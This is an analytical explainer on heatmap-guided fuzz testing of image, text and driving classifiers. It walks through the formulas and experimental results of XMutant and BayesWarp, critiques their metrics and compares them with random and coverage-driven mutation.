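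Because the second rule adds up heat instead of averaging it, a large cluster of pixels with low heat can give a control point a large weight. There are 81 pixels within 5 pixels of a control point, counting its own. If they all had a heat of 0.08, the point's weight would be 2.3, three times that of the point in the example. The cut-off at 0.1 prevents this, but if the heat were 0.2 throughout, the weight would be 5.8. A point with a heat of 0.9 in all nine pixels of its window, and none elsewhere, would get 7.0. The window rule would favour the second point by 4.5 to 1, but the cluster rule would favour it by only 1.2 to 1. Points on the outside of a digit have the most empty background around them, so they probably gain the most weight this way when the background has some heat.

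### Moving it towards the attractor

The clusters also provide a direction. XMutant moves the chosen point towards its attractor, the heat-weighted centre of the pixels in its cluster:

aₖ = Σᵢ H[pᵢ] · pᵢ / Σᵢ H[pᵢ]

In the example, the total heat is 1.8. The attractor's horizontal coordinate is (0.9 · 4 + 0.6 · 5 + 0.3 · 4) / 1.8 = 4.33, and its vertical coordinate is (0.9 · 2 + 0.6 · 2 + 0.3 · 3) / 1.8 = 2.17. This puts the attractor about 2.34 pixels from the control point, almost directly to its right.

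XMutant picks the step length uniformly at random from 0 to 1.2 pixels. An average step of 0.6 pixels moves the point from (2, 2) to about (2.60, 2.04). Reaching the attractor would take about four such steps, but XMutant recomputes the heatmap after every mutation, so by the next round the attractor may have moved and XMutant may pick a different point.

Half of the random operator's possible directions lead away from the attractor, and its successive steps partly cancel out. Four steps towards a fixed attractor would move a point 2.4 pixels on average, while four steps at random angles typically leave it only about 1.4 pixels from where it started. To separate the effect of the direction from the effect of which point is chosen, Chen and colleagues also tested a version that picks points by cluster weight but moves them at a random angle.

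The formula gives no direction when the heat is spread evenly around a control point, because the attractor then coincides with the point. This would happen to the point with nine equally hot pixels in the earlier comparison, even though XMutant would often pick that point because of its high weight.

The positions of the hot pixels determine the direction of the move, and the sign of the gradient is not used. Suppose the three hot pixels in the example are blank background just outside the stroke of a 3. Moving the control point towards them pushes the edge of the stroke outward, which mainly adds ink in the hot area. The extra ink may lower the classifier's confidence in "3", or raise it, which would make the mutation counterproductive. SmoothGrad, as XMutant uses it, gives the same heat in both cases, so the attractor and the move are also the same.

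The direction in which the edge moves also depends on the heatmap method. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, only inked pixels can be hot, so the attractor tends to lie inside the ink. A control point on the edge of a stroke will therefore usually move inward and thin the stroke. SmoothGrad can also highlight blank pixels, so it can make a stroke grow into a gap, such as the gaps on the left of a 3.

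XMutant keeps a changed digit even if the change was counterproductive and made the classifier more confident, because it has no fitness score. Other fuzzers use this score to measure how close an input is to causing a failure. Chen and colleagues left it out to measure the effect of the heatmap on its own. Prazeres, by contrast, kept a mutated digit only if its fitness score had improved by more than a set threshold. A tester could combine such a check with the attractor. This would require comparing confidences, which the classifier already computes, after each mutation.

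### Why use a heatmap when gradients are available?

All three heatmap methods that XMutant uses on digits already require gradients, so it may seem simpler to follow the gradient directly, as a pixel-level attack does. XMutant can't, because it changes control points, and the gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't say how to move a control point. By the chain rule, the effect of moving control point k on the class score S is

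∂S/∂pₖ = Σᵢ (∂S/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂pₖ)

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A backward pass through the classifier gives the first factor. The second is how much each pixel changes when the control point moves, which depends on the drawing step. An ordinary drawing library returns the finished picture without these derivatives.

XMutant's weighting rules bridge this gap by assuming that moving a control point mainly affects the pixels near it. This is reasonable for Bézier curves, since each piece depends on only four points. The heat around a control point is still only a rough guide to the effect of moving it, because the point may barely affect the hottest pixels in its cluster, particularly if they lie away from the curve. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the heatmap as a heuristic signal that doesn't need to be fully accurate.

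A tester could also measure the effect of each control point directly. For the 3 with 13 points, the tester would nudge each of the 26 coordinates in turn, redraw the digit and see how the confidence changes. This would take 26 redrawings and 26 forward passes per round, and it would show which direction lowers the confidence. SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies needs more passes and doesn't show the direction, although Grad-CAM++ needs much less computation than either method. Chen and colleagues compared XMutant with the random operator and three pixel-level tools, but not with direct measurement, so their experiments can't show whether a heatmap is the best way to choose a move, only whether it improves on the alternatives they tested.

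Both approaches need a curve description that suits the images. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) applies DeepJanus to MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). It doesn't use DeepJanus on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), because tracing and redrawing outlines can't produce a suitable description of such detailed images.

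## How can a heatmap confine pixel changes to part of an image?

A fuzzer that changes pixels directly doesn't need a curve description, so it works on photographs as well as digits. It can use the heatmap as a mask, changing only the pixels in hot areas. This is stricter than the rule Chen and colleagues use in XMutant, which only makes hotter parts more likely to be chosen. A fuzzer with a mask will never change an important area that scores too low on the heatmap, while XMutant may still change it sometimes.

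### The saliency-map attack

The idea comes from adversarial attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built an attack that chooses a wrong class t and computes a heatmap for reaching it. For every pixel, the attack calculates how fast each class's output F would change if the pixel became brighter. On MNIST this gives 784 times 10 derivatives. The score of pixel i is

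S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

The score is 0 if the first factor is negative or the sum is positive. A pixel is hot only if brightening it raises the output for the target class and lowers the combined output for the other classes. The same formula with the signs reversed finds pixels to darken. Unlike the heatmaps in XMutant, this one shows whether to brighten or darken a pixel and which wrong class the change would favour.

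Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs. In an example by Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, while another has −0.5 for the target and −6 for the others. Each fails one condition on its own. Their derivatives sum to 4.5 for the target and −5.9 for the other classes, so the pair meets both conditions and scores about 26.6. An MNIST image has 306,936 possible pairs, and scoring larger groups would take far more computation.

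This example fits raw scores such as logits, but Papernot and colleagues define the outputs as softmax confidences. Confidences add up to 1, so the other classes together lose exactly what the target gains. The two factors would then have the same size, the score would be the square of the target's derivative, and pairing would not help any pixel that fails on its own.

The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full white, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the classifier outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. On MNIST, it reached the target class 97% of the time and changed 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 pixels in 16 rounds. The changed pixels can lie anywhere in the image, so the result is a digit with white speckles that are unlikely in real handwriting.

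### From single pixels to areas

Later papers used heatmaps to restrict existing attacks. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) changes only pixels that support the true label, because pixels that count against it already help the attacker. *CAMERAS* (2021) confines a repeated gradient attack to the hottest areas of a photograph. This made the changes much harder to see, and the attack still fooled the classifier about as often as the unconfined version.

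*Fooling Object Detectors* (2021) also had to consider the shape of the changed area, because its rules allowed changes to at most 2% of the pixels, in no more than 10 connected regions. The attack computes a SmoothGrad map and starts from the pixels whose values in the map exceed a threshold.

The heat can also determine how much to change each pixel. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) change only nearly black or nearly white pixels with large SHAP values, and change the brightness more where the SHAP value is larger. With their suggested starting settings, a pixel with a SHAP value 2 standard deviations in size changes by 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and one at 4 standard deviations changes by 0.2. They say they push pixels that count against the class further towards black or white, but their formula moves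 these pixels towards the middle of the scale too.

On MNIST, this attack changed the classifier's answer for 60% of images, compared with 34% for a gradient attack that changes every pixel by the same amount. It also did better on two collections of faces, but the gradient attack did better on photographs of cats and dogs, changing the answer for 98% of images compared with 89%. Mollard and colleagues matched the strength of the two attacks by eye, so the exact differences don't mean much. Their attack also changes each image only once, whereas a fuzzer would keep searching for more failures.

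Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a fuzzer on this principle in *DeepSensitive*. It uses DeepLIFT to select pixels, then perturbs them to make new tests. DeepLIFT scores inputs by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

A fuzzer can also confine its changes without a heatmap. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (2019) divides the image into regions and uses a reward to choose a region and a change to make there, such as blur or higher contrast. Changing one region at a time could itself be more effective than changing the whole image. To show that the heatmap helps, a tester would have to compare the regions it selects with regions of the same size chosen another way.

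### How BayesWarp draws its region

BayesWarp turns the heatmap into a few rectangles and keeps its changes inside them. Duan and colleagues built three versions, which use Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each follows the same steps:

1. Compute the heatmap of the seed and keep the hottest 10% of pixels.
2. Group these pixels into patches. Two pixels belong to the same patch if they touch, even at a corner.
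3. Drop patches below a minimum size.
4. Draw the smallest possible box around each remaining patch.
5. Merge two boxes if they overlap enough or if their centres are less than 6 pixels apart.
6. Rank the boxes by the total heat inside them and add them to the region in that order, up to at most 60% of the image.

In step 5, BayesWarp merges two boxes if their overlap, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, exceeds 0.3. For example, it merges two boxes of equal size that share half their area, because their overlap is 1/3.

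| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Pixels left after step 1 | about 78 | about 102 | about 5,018 |
| Minimum patch size | 25 | 50 | 250 |
| Most patches that can remain | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Largest allowed region, in pixels | 470 | 614 | 30,105 |

The minimum patch size is strict on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. BayesWarp keeps a patch only if it contains at least about half of the remaining pixels. It can keep two patches only if together they contain at least 100 of the 102 remaining pixels, so it rarely has anything to merge. If the remaining pixels form three patches of 34, BayesWarp drops them all. Duan and colleagues don't describe a fallback for an image with no patch left. On ImageNet, a patch has to contain only 5% of the remaining pixels, so several separate parts of an object can stay in the region.

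The minimum size may also have affected a test of the 10% setting. Duan and colleagues tried keeping 5%, 10% and 20% of the pixels on CIFAR-10, and the number of different wrong classes peaked near 10%. Keeping 5% leaves only 51 pixels. If they kept the minimum at 50, an image could end up without a region because just a few pixels were separate from the main cluster, so the poorer result at 5% wouldn't show that a smaller region is worse.

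The boxes can be much larger than the patches. A compact patch of 100 pixels fits in a 10 by 10 box, which covers about 10% of a CIFAR-10 image. But a diagonal streak 20 columns wide and 3 pixels thick has only 60 pixels and needs a 20 by 22 box, which covers 43% of the image. Most of that box may be cold. The 60% limit is also high enough that the region may contain an entire MNIST digit, since the digits are scaled to fit a 20 by 20 square, which covers 51% of the image.

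Including cold pixels can be useful. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline leaves the gaps on the left of a 3 cold, so a mask of only hot pixels would prevent changes there. A box around the stroke can include those gaps.

The type of heatmap also affects the region. According to Duan and colleagues, Grad-CAM gives coarse regions that may miss fine details, Integrated Gradients can give fragmented ones, and SmoothGrad gives more stable and coherent ones. Fragmentation is a particular problem here because of the minimum patch size. Grad-CAM can become extremely coarse on small images. VGG's 14 by 14 grid shrinks to 2 by 2 for a 32 by 32 pixel image, unless the tester enlarges the image first or uses an earlier layer.

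BayesWarp computes the heatmap once per seed, whereas XMutant recomputes it after every mutation. With a limit of 10,000 mutations per seed, a single heatmap adds little computation, since even the 1,000 forward passes of LIME would add only 10% to the number of classifier runs. The drawback of computing it once is that the region still reflects the original image after the fuzzer has changed that image considerably.

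### What the search tries to maximise

Once it has a region, BayesWarp chooses a target class and looks for changes that make the classifier prefer it to the original class. It scores each mutated image x with an objective:

f(x) = λ · Cₜ − (1 − λ) · Cₒ, where λ = Cₜ / (Cₜ + Cₒ)

Cₜ is the classifier's confidence in the target class, and Cₒ is its confidence in the original class. If Cₒ starts at 0.90 and Cₜ at 0.05, λ is 0.053 and the objective is 0.053 · 0.05 − 0.947 · 0.90, or −0.85. If mutations then bring Cₒ to 0.45 and Cₜ to 0.50, λ rises to 0.526 and the objective to +0.05.

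Duan and colleagues explain λ as a gradual shift of emphasis, from weakening the original class at the start to strengthening the target class later. But the weights cancel out:

f(x) = (Cₜ² − Cₒ²) / (Cₜ + Cₒ) = Cₜ − Cₒ

The objective is the confidence in the target class minus the confidence in the original class, so the example gives 0.05 − 0.90 and 0.50 − 0.45. Lowering the original class's confidence by 0.01 increases the objective as much as raising the target's by 0.01, so BayesWarp would behave the same without λ.

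A positive objective always means a failure, because the original class no longer has the highest confidence. A failure is also possible when the objective is negative, if a third class has higher confidence than both the original and the target. For example, with 0.40 for the original class, 0.10 for the target and 0.45 for another class, the objective is −0.30, but BayesWarp still saves the image because it counts any prediction other than the original class as a failure.

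The objective is also nearly flat when the classifier is very confident. Suppose only two classes matter and the original class's logit is 12 higher than the target's. A mutation that cuts this gap to 9 closes a quarter of it but raises the objective by only 0.0002. On MNIST, BayesWarp treats an improvement below 0.0005 as a sign that the search has stalled. An objective based on the logits would reflect the mutation's progress.

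This could partly explain why BayesWarp found failures for fewer than half of its MNIST seeds, though Duan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to each digit having fewer plausible alternative classes.

### Searching inside the region

The region may contain hundreds or thousands of pixels, too many to adjust one by one with 10,000 mutations. BayesWarp therefore lays a coarse grid over the region and searches for one brightness change per grid cell. It then enlarges the grid to full resolution, blending neighbouring cells so that the change varies smoothly. The grid is 4 by 4 on ImageNet and 2 by 2 on CIFAR-10.

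On MNIST the grid is 1 by 1, so the search chooses a single brightness change for the whole region. If it adds 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the black background in the region turns dark grey and the white ink stays roughly the same. If it subtracts 0.3, the ink fades and the background hardly changes. The search can't fill the gaps of a 3 with white ink while leaving the rest of the region black. Its changes are much cruder than those of XMutant, which can extend one end of a stroke.

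BayesWarp chooses the values with Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching with few trials. It fits a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, to the grid settings it has already tried and their objective values. The model predicts the objective for an untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so the uncertainty is low near tried settings and high far away from them.

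In each round, BayesWarp draws 32 random steps from the current setting and gives each resulting setting u a score:

a(u) = μ(u) + κ · σ(u)

Here μ is the predicted objective, σ is the uncertainty, and κ is 1. Suppose one candidate has a predicted objective of −0.38 with an uncertainty of 0.03, and another has −0.45 with 0.20. Their scores are −0.35 and −0.25, so BayesWarp tries the second candidate, although its predicted objective is lower. If the result is good, the search continues from a promising area it would otherwise have missed, and even a poor result gives the model information about that area.

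Only the winning candidate goes to the classifier. The other 31 just get a prediction from the Gaussian process, so they don't use the budget. An ordinary Gaussian process becomes very slow after thousands of observations, because it compares each one with all the others. BayesWarp uses a sparse version that summarises them with a smaller set of representative points: 64 for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 256 for ImageNet.

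This method seems excessive for the single value on MNIST. A tester could instead try 200 evenly spaced brightness values, which would cover the whole range and use 2% of the budget. The method makes more sense for the 16 cells on ImageNet, where trying three values per cell would require 43 million combinations.

When a step brings too little improvement, BayesWarp adds random noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.05 to the image, so even on MNIST it changes more than the brightness value. The formula adds this noise to every pixel, although Duan and colleagues write that the search restricts mutations to the region. The Gaussian process has no record of the noise, so its predictions become less reliable as the noise builds up.

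The description of the update is also inconsistent. In the equations, each round adds only the latest step to the image, while in the pseudocode it adds the sum of all steps so far, even though the image already contains the earlier ones. After three steps of 0.05, the region would be brighter by 0.15 under the equations and by 0.30 under the pseudocode. The pseudocode could also produce quite different images for the same grid setting, depending on the path the search took.

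After each step, BayesWarp limits pixel values to the original range extended by 10% at each end. On a scale from 0 to 255, they can run from about −26 to 281. An ordinary image file can't store values below 0 or above 255, so a tester who saves such an image should check that the classifier still misclassifies the saved version.

Duan and colleagues call BayesWarp a white-box method, meaning that it needs access to the network's internals. Only computing the heatmap requires this access, because the search uses only the classifier's confidences. With a LIME heatmap, the same procedure would work on a classifier that a tester can query but not inspect.

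### Working through the wrong classes

BayesWarp first targets the wrong class with the highest confidence on the seed. If the seed is a 3 and the classifier's confidences are 0.90 for "3", 0.05 for "8" and 0.02 for "5", it starts with "8". After using that class's share of the budget, it returns to the unchanged seed, resets the grid to zero and targets "5". The region stays the same for every target because BayesWarp computes the heatmap only once.

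An attack that stopped at the easiest wrong class would keep turning 3s into 8s. The schedule forces the search to try other classes, but BayesWarp uses the same region for each target, even though turning a 3 into an 8 requires changing different parts of it than turning it into a 5. The map by Papernot and colleagues depends on the target class, and Grad-CAM can also produce a separate map for each class. A version of BayesWarp that drew a new region for each target would need only one more heatmap per class.

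The mutation budget for each target class also shrinks when there are many classes. Duan and colleagues set the total at 10,000 mutations per seed and don't state how many go to each target. An even split would give each of the nine wrong digits about 1,100 mutations, but each of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet only 10. Ten observations give a Gaussian process very little information about a 16-cell grid. More mutations per class would provide more observations to learn from, but the search would then never reach most of the classes.

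### Choosing seeds by heatmap

Comparing the heatmaps of many images can also help a tester decide which ones to start from. *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks* points out that testers usually draw these starting images, or seeds, at random from the training or test images. Duan and colleagues also drew theirs at random, taking 100 correctly classified training images per collection.

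Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A DNN Fuzz Testing Method Based on Gradient-weighted Class Activation Map*, describe a fuzzer that selects seed images by using Grad-CAM heatmaps to judge how distinctive each image's features are. It then applies adversarial perturbations only to the high-heat areas, which is meant to keep the images realistic. They report that the method improved the accuracy and robustness of the classifiers they tested.

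Heat concentrated in a small area is a plausible sign that an image has distinctive features. Such an image suits a fuzzer with a mask, since a small region contains most of what the classifier relies on. If the heat spreads thinly over the whole image, the hottest 10% of pixels may be barely hotter than the rest, so the choice of region is nearly arbitrary. Concentrated heat would also help BayesWarp on CIFAR-10, where scattered patches can fall below the minimum size.

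But an image with distinctive features may also be easy for the classifier to recognise, and so harder to turn into a failure. Selecting seeds this way also shifts the tests towards clear images, although a classifier in use will encounter unclear ones too. A tester who only wants to find failures quickly could choose the seeds on which the original class has the smallest lead over the next one. This takes one forward pass per image and no heatmap, so it would be a sensible baseline for any heatmap-based choice of seeds.

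## How much faster does it find failures than random mutation?

On handwritten digits, the best version of XMutant found failures for 70% of its seeds within about 180 mutations per seed, while a random fuzzer needed 1,000. Using the heatmap nearly doubled the time per mutation, so XMutant was about three times as fast in running time. Chen and colleagues give higher figures, up to seven times faster and 125% more failures, but both depend on when in the run they compare the two fuzzers.

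### The digit experiment

After removing the misclassified digits, Chen and colleagues ran both fuzzers on the remaining 1,977 MNIST digits, about 200 per class, with up to 1,000 mutations per digit. The classifier is a small convolutional network with 98.99% accuracy on the test images.

The baseline is the random mutation from Riccio and Tonella's DeepJanus, which picks both the control point and the angle at random. Both fuzzers use the same range of step lengths, so they differ only in how they choose the point and the direction.

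The table gives the percentage of seeds with a failure after a given number of mutations. These three versions of XMutant choose a point based on the heat in its cluster and move it towards its attractor.

| Fuzzer | 100 mutations | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMutant with SmoothGrad | 44% | 77% | 96% | 99% |
| XMutant with Grad-CAM++ | 36% | 74% | 97% | 99% |
| XMutant with Integrated Gradients | 34% | 60% | 85% | 92% |
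| Random baseline | 6% | 15% | 43% | 70% |

Six other versions used the heatmap only to choose the point and moved it at a random angle. They ended between 76% and 82%, much closer to the baseline.

These counts are correct only if every mutated digit keeps its label. Human judges agreed that the label still applied for about 70% of XMutant's failures and a smaller share of the baseline's, so counting only those failures would widen XMutant's relative lead.

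The gap is far too large to come from the choice of seeds. With 1,977 seeds, the sampling error on a rate of 44% is about 2 percentage points either way. The p-values that Chen and colleagues report are less informative, because they are below 10⁻¹⁶⁰ for all nine versions and hardly differ between the strongest and the weakest. A signed-rank test gives values of this size when one curve lies above another at each of 1,000 steps, so the test probably treated every point on the failure curve as a separate observation. But the points aren't independent, because each one includes all the earlier failures. The p-values therefore show that XMutant stayed ahead for nearly the whole run, but they are a poor measure of how far ahead it was.

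### What the headline figures measure

The 125% figure compares the fuzzers after 500 mutations, half the budget. By then, XMutant with Grad-CAM++ had found failures for 97% of the seeds, about 125% more than the baseline's 43%. The difference is roughly 1,070 seeds.

Other stopping points give very different percentages. After 100 mutations, XMutant with SmoothGrad had found failures for about seven times as many seeds as the baseline. After 1,000, it had found them for only 41% more, because it had already found failures for almost every seed while the baseline was still catching up.

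The claim of "seven times faster" comes from a different measure, called relative efficiency. Chen and colleagues plot the failure rate against the number of mutations, compute the area under each curve up to some point, and divide XMutant's area by the baseline's. A seed that fails earlier adds more to the area. With a budget of 100 mutations, for example, a failure at mutation 20 adds 80 and a failure at mutation 90 adds 10.

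This ratio is higher for faster fuzzers, but it also depends on the mutation budget, so it doesn't measure how many times faster one fuzzer is than another. Suppose that one fuzzer makes every seed fail at mutation 30 and another at mutation 90, so the first is three times as fast. With a budget of 100 mutations, their areas are 70 and 10 per seed, which gives the first a relative efficiency of 7. With a budget of 1,000, the areas are 970 and 910, and its relative efficiency is only 1.07.

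The same thing happens in the digit experiment:

| Relative efficiency after | 100 mutations | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 7.00 | 6.37 | 4.03 | 2.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4.81 | 5.54 | 3.84 | 2.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.54 | 4.92 | 3.26 | 1.86 |

By 1,000 mutations, the baseline's area is about 40% of the largest possible area, so even a fuzzer that made every seed fail on its first mutation would score only about 2.5. A score of 2.12 is close to that maximum, so the fall from 7 to about 2 doesn't mean that the guidance stops working.

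Another way to compare the fuzzers is to count the mutations each needs to reach the same failure rate, which shows how much work the heatmap saves. XMutant with SmoothGrad reached 44% after 100 mutations, while the baseline took 500 to reach 43%. To reach 70%, its highest rate, the baseline needed about 5.6 times as many mutations as XMutant. By this measure, XMutant's advantage stays at five times or slightly more, regardless of the mutation budget.

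### The cost of the heatmaps

Mutation counts don't include the time XMutant spends on heatmaps. Chen and colleagues found that SmoothGrad added 87% to the time of a baseline round, Grad-CAM++ 79% and Integrated Gradients 52%.

This order is surprising, because Grad-CAM++ needs only one partial backward pass, while Integrated Gradients usually needs at least 20 full ones. The number of passes clearly didn't determine the time here. On such a small network, a graphics processor can run many copies of a digit together in little extra time, and fixed delays in the software may matter more. Chen and colleagues expect that running more passes in parallel would reduce the overhead further.

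Combining these overheads with the failure rates gives the speed-up in running time. The number of mutations in the next table is interpolated because the published rates are for every 100 mutations.

| Fuzzer | Mutations to reach 70% | Extra time per mutation | Total time, in baseline mutations | Speed-up in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 1,000 | none | 1,000 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | about 180 | 87% | about 340 | 3.0 |
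| Grad-CAM++ | about 190 | 79% | about 340 | 2.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 270 | 52% | about 410 | 2.4 |

Integrated Gradients needs half as many mutations again as SmoothGrad but makes up some of the difference with its cheaper heatmaps.

Chen and colleagues adjust for time differently. They divide the relative efficiency (the area ratio) by one plus the overhead. For SmoothGrad at 100 mutations, this gives 7.00 / 1.87 = 3.74. At 1,000 mutations it gives only 1.13, because the area ratio has fallen by then.

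Their adjustment shows that heatmaps can take more time than they save. Three of the six versions that move points at a random angle scored below 1, and the lowest, which used Grad-CAM++, scored 0.58. These versions needed slightly fewer mutations than the baseline, but not enough to make up for the time spent computing heatmaps.

### Film reviews, and why LIME was too slow

The other two experiments apply the same loop to inputs that aren't digits. In the first, the classifier is an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word, and it labels film reviews as positive or negative with 85.25% accuracy. Chen and colleagues started from 174 correctly classified reviews and allowed 100 mutations for each.

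An explanation of a review scores each word, so XMutant doesn't have to transfer scores from pixels to control points. It picks a word at random, weighted by the scores, and either replaces it with a synonym or adds a synonym after it. Gradients need an extra step because words aren't numbers. The classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, and XMutant computes a score for each number, then combines these into one score per word.

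After 100 mutations, XMutant had found failures for 76% of the reviews with either LIME or Integrated Gradients and about 55% with SmoothGrad, compared with 32% for the random baseline. Much of the lead that LIME and Integrated Gradients have over SmoothGrad probably comes from their signed scores, which let XMutant strengthen only the words that count against the current answer.

Integrated Gradients reached 31% after 20 mutations, while the baseline needed about 90. But Integrated Gradients had an overhead of 147% on text, so its running time was only slightly more than half the baseline's. SmoothGrad needed 30 mutations to reach 31%, but its overhead was only 35%, so it took slightly less time than Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients is worth using when a tester wants the failures that SmoothGrad doesn't find within the budget.

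LIME's overhead was 23,663%, because each explanation requires running the classifier many times. The baseline could make about 238 mutations, more than twice its limit for each review, in the time XMutant takes to make one with LIME. Chen and colleagues conclude that LIME is unsuitable for test generation.

That conclusion comes only from experiments on text, with a fuzzer that computes a new explanation after every mutation. LIME's running time would matter less in a fuzzer that computes one heatmap per seed, as BayesWarp does. Fuzzing with LIME also found as many failures as fuzzing with Integrated Gradients, so LIME's explanations were good enough to guide the fuzzer.

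### Simulated driving

In the driving experiment, each input is a road, and twelve control points determine its course. A network called DAVE-2 steers a car through a simulator using pictures from the car's camera, and a failure means the car leaves the road. Chen and colleagues generated 60 roads and kept the 55 on which the car drove successfully.

One drive produces a long series of camera pictures, each with its own heatmap. XMutant measures how much the heatmap changes from one picture to the next:

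∇Hₜ = (1/wh) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |Hₜ₋₁[i, j] − Hₜ[i, j]|

Here w and h are the width and height of the heatmap. XMutant averages this value over the stretch of road after each control point and uses the average as the point's weight. This follows earlier work that found that rapidly changing heatmaps tend to accompany poor driving. A control point is therefore more likely to be chosen if the network's behaviour is already erratic on the stretch after it. XMutant uses the heatmaps here to identify moments in the drive, rather than places in the image as it does for digits.

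XMutant then moves the chosen point sideways by half the road's width. One set of versions moves it towards the side of the camera image with more heat, another towards the side with less, and a third picks a side at random.

After 30 mutations, the best versions of XMutant had found failures for 95% of the roads and the baseline for 84%. With only 55 roads, that is a difference of six. Chen and colleagues report results only up to this point in an earlier version of their paper, but the published version continues to 40 mutations, by which time the baseline has also reached 95%. Neither fuzzer made the car fail on the last few roads, so the benefit is again in speed. XMutant reached 95% within 15 mutations when it used Grad-CAM++ and moved towards the hotter side.

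Generating the heatmaps added only 16% to 19% to the time for each round, since running the simulator takes up most of it. Even with this overhead, XMutant with Grad-CAM++ reached 95% in less than half the baseline's time. Heatmaps therefore offer more benefit when testing a program that is slow to run than when testing a small digit classifier, even if the saving in mutations is smaller.

Chen and colleagues also measured the car's largest distance from the centre of the road and the size of its steering movements before and after 6,622 mutations by each fuzzer. The baseline's typical mutation made almost no difference, and the changes for better and worse were roughly balanced. XMutant's mutations made the driving worse on average, and more of them made it much worse.

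Using the heatmap to choose the direction added little. After 10 mutations with Grad-CAM++, moving the point towards the hotter side had led to failures on 75% of the roads, the same as moving it to a random side. Moving it towards the colder side had led to failures on 87%. With SmoothGrad, also after 10 mutations, the hotter side did slightly better than a random side and the colder side slightly worse, so neither rule is reliable.

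Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simulator. The same road can produce different behaviour on two runs, and small steering errors build up along the way, so it is hard to identify a good direction from one drive. The choice is also simpler than on digits because there are only two directions, so a random pick gets the better one half the time. Whether a move makes the road harder also depends on the neighbouring points, because moving a point to the right can sharpen one bend and straighten another. Knowing which side of the picture has more heat doesn't help predict these effects.

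IATG, a 2024 test generator for driving software, uses the explanation to pick objects instead of points on the road. It computes a heatmap for a steering network's decision, finds the objects in the camera picture that influenced the decision most, and replaces them with others of the same kind, such as one car with another. The replacement comes either from a real photograph or from a network that redraws part of the picture. In experiments, IATG misled the steering network more than semSensFuzz, an existing fuzzer for driving images. semSensFuzz also misled the network more when it used IATG's method of selecting objects. This second comparison is more useful for judging the heatmap because it changes only how the fuzzer chooses the object.

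### How far the result carries over

The baseline in all three of XMutant's experiments chooses mutations at random, which on digits is only a small part of what DeepJanus does. Riccio and Tonella built DeepJanus as an evolutionary search that maintains 100 pairs of similar digits over as many as 4,000 generations. It scores each digit by the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label, and uses these scores to search for pairs in which the classifier gets one digit right and the other wrong. A second score rewards pairs that differ from those already found. Chen and colleagues say only that their baseline picks a point and direction at random, so it appears to use neither the evolving pairs nor the scores.

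XMutant has no such score either, so the comparison isolates the effect of the heatmap. It doesn't show that XMutant beats DeepJanus at DeepJanus's own task, mapping the boundary between right and wrong answers. A random fuzzer would also be a stronger baseline if it undid every mutation that raised the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

A fuzzer can find failures much faster than random selection without using a heatmap. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) describes a fuzzer for systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules. The fuzzer chooses which inputs to pursue by combining five signals, including how novel an input is and whether it violates a constraint. On one image dataset of simple shapes, it found failures at a rate of 12.68%, compared with 1.13% for random selection with the same mutations and budget. It also did better on the other eight combinations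 of dataset and model. The experiments also include five existing fuzzers, so readers can see how much of the gain is specific to the new method. XMutant's digit experiment doesn't compare its heatmap guidance with any other kind that works on the same control points.

Step length may also affect the size of XMutant's advantage. The distance random steps cover grows only with the square root of their number. Doubling the step length would therefore cut the number of random steps needed to cover a given distance to about a quarter, but the number of directed steps only to half. Riccio and Tonella limited steps to 0.6 on digits, half the limit in the XMutant experiments. XMutant's lead over the baseline would probably have been larger with their setting and smaller with longer steps.

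The speedup also depends on the quality of the classifier. Riccio and Tonella trained two versions of the same digit network, with accuracies of 99.11% and 84.34%. The weaker version failed on digits that closely resembled the originals. A random fuzzer would find such failures quickly, so a heatmap would save less time. Chen and colleagues tested only one digit network, which was accurate.

All of the tested networks are small by current standards. The digit network has two convolutional layers and DAVE-2 has three, while networks for photographs often have dozens. SmoothGrad's 87% overhead is unlikely to carry over to those larger networks, because each round of the digit baseline includes redrawing the curves as well as running a tiny classifier. On a large network, the classifier would take up most of a round, and SmoothGrad's 50 forward and 50 backward passes could make each round many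 times longer. Grad-CAM++ would be the safer choice there because it needs far fewer passes, although it was no faster than SmoothGrad on digits.

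## How does it compare with coverage-driven mutation?

XMutant and BayesWarp both found more failures than the coverage-driven fuzzers in their experiments. BayesWarp did so while activating a smaller share of the network's neurons, the measure many of those fuzzers are designed to increase. But the fuzzers also differ from these two tools in how they change images, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the heatmap.

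### What neuron coverage measures

Coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where it means the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A bug in a line that no test runs stays hidden, so low coverage is a warning. This doesn't carry over to a neural network, because nearly every image runs the same lines of code. Neuron coverage therefore counts neurons instead of lines:

coverage = (neurons with an output above t on at least one test image) / (all neurons)

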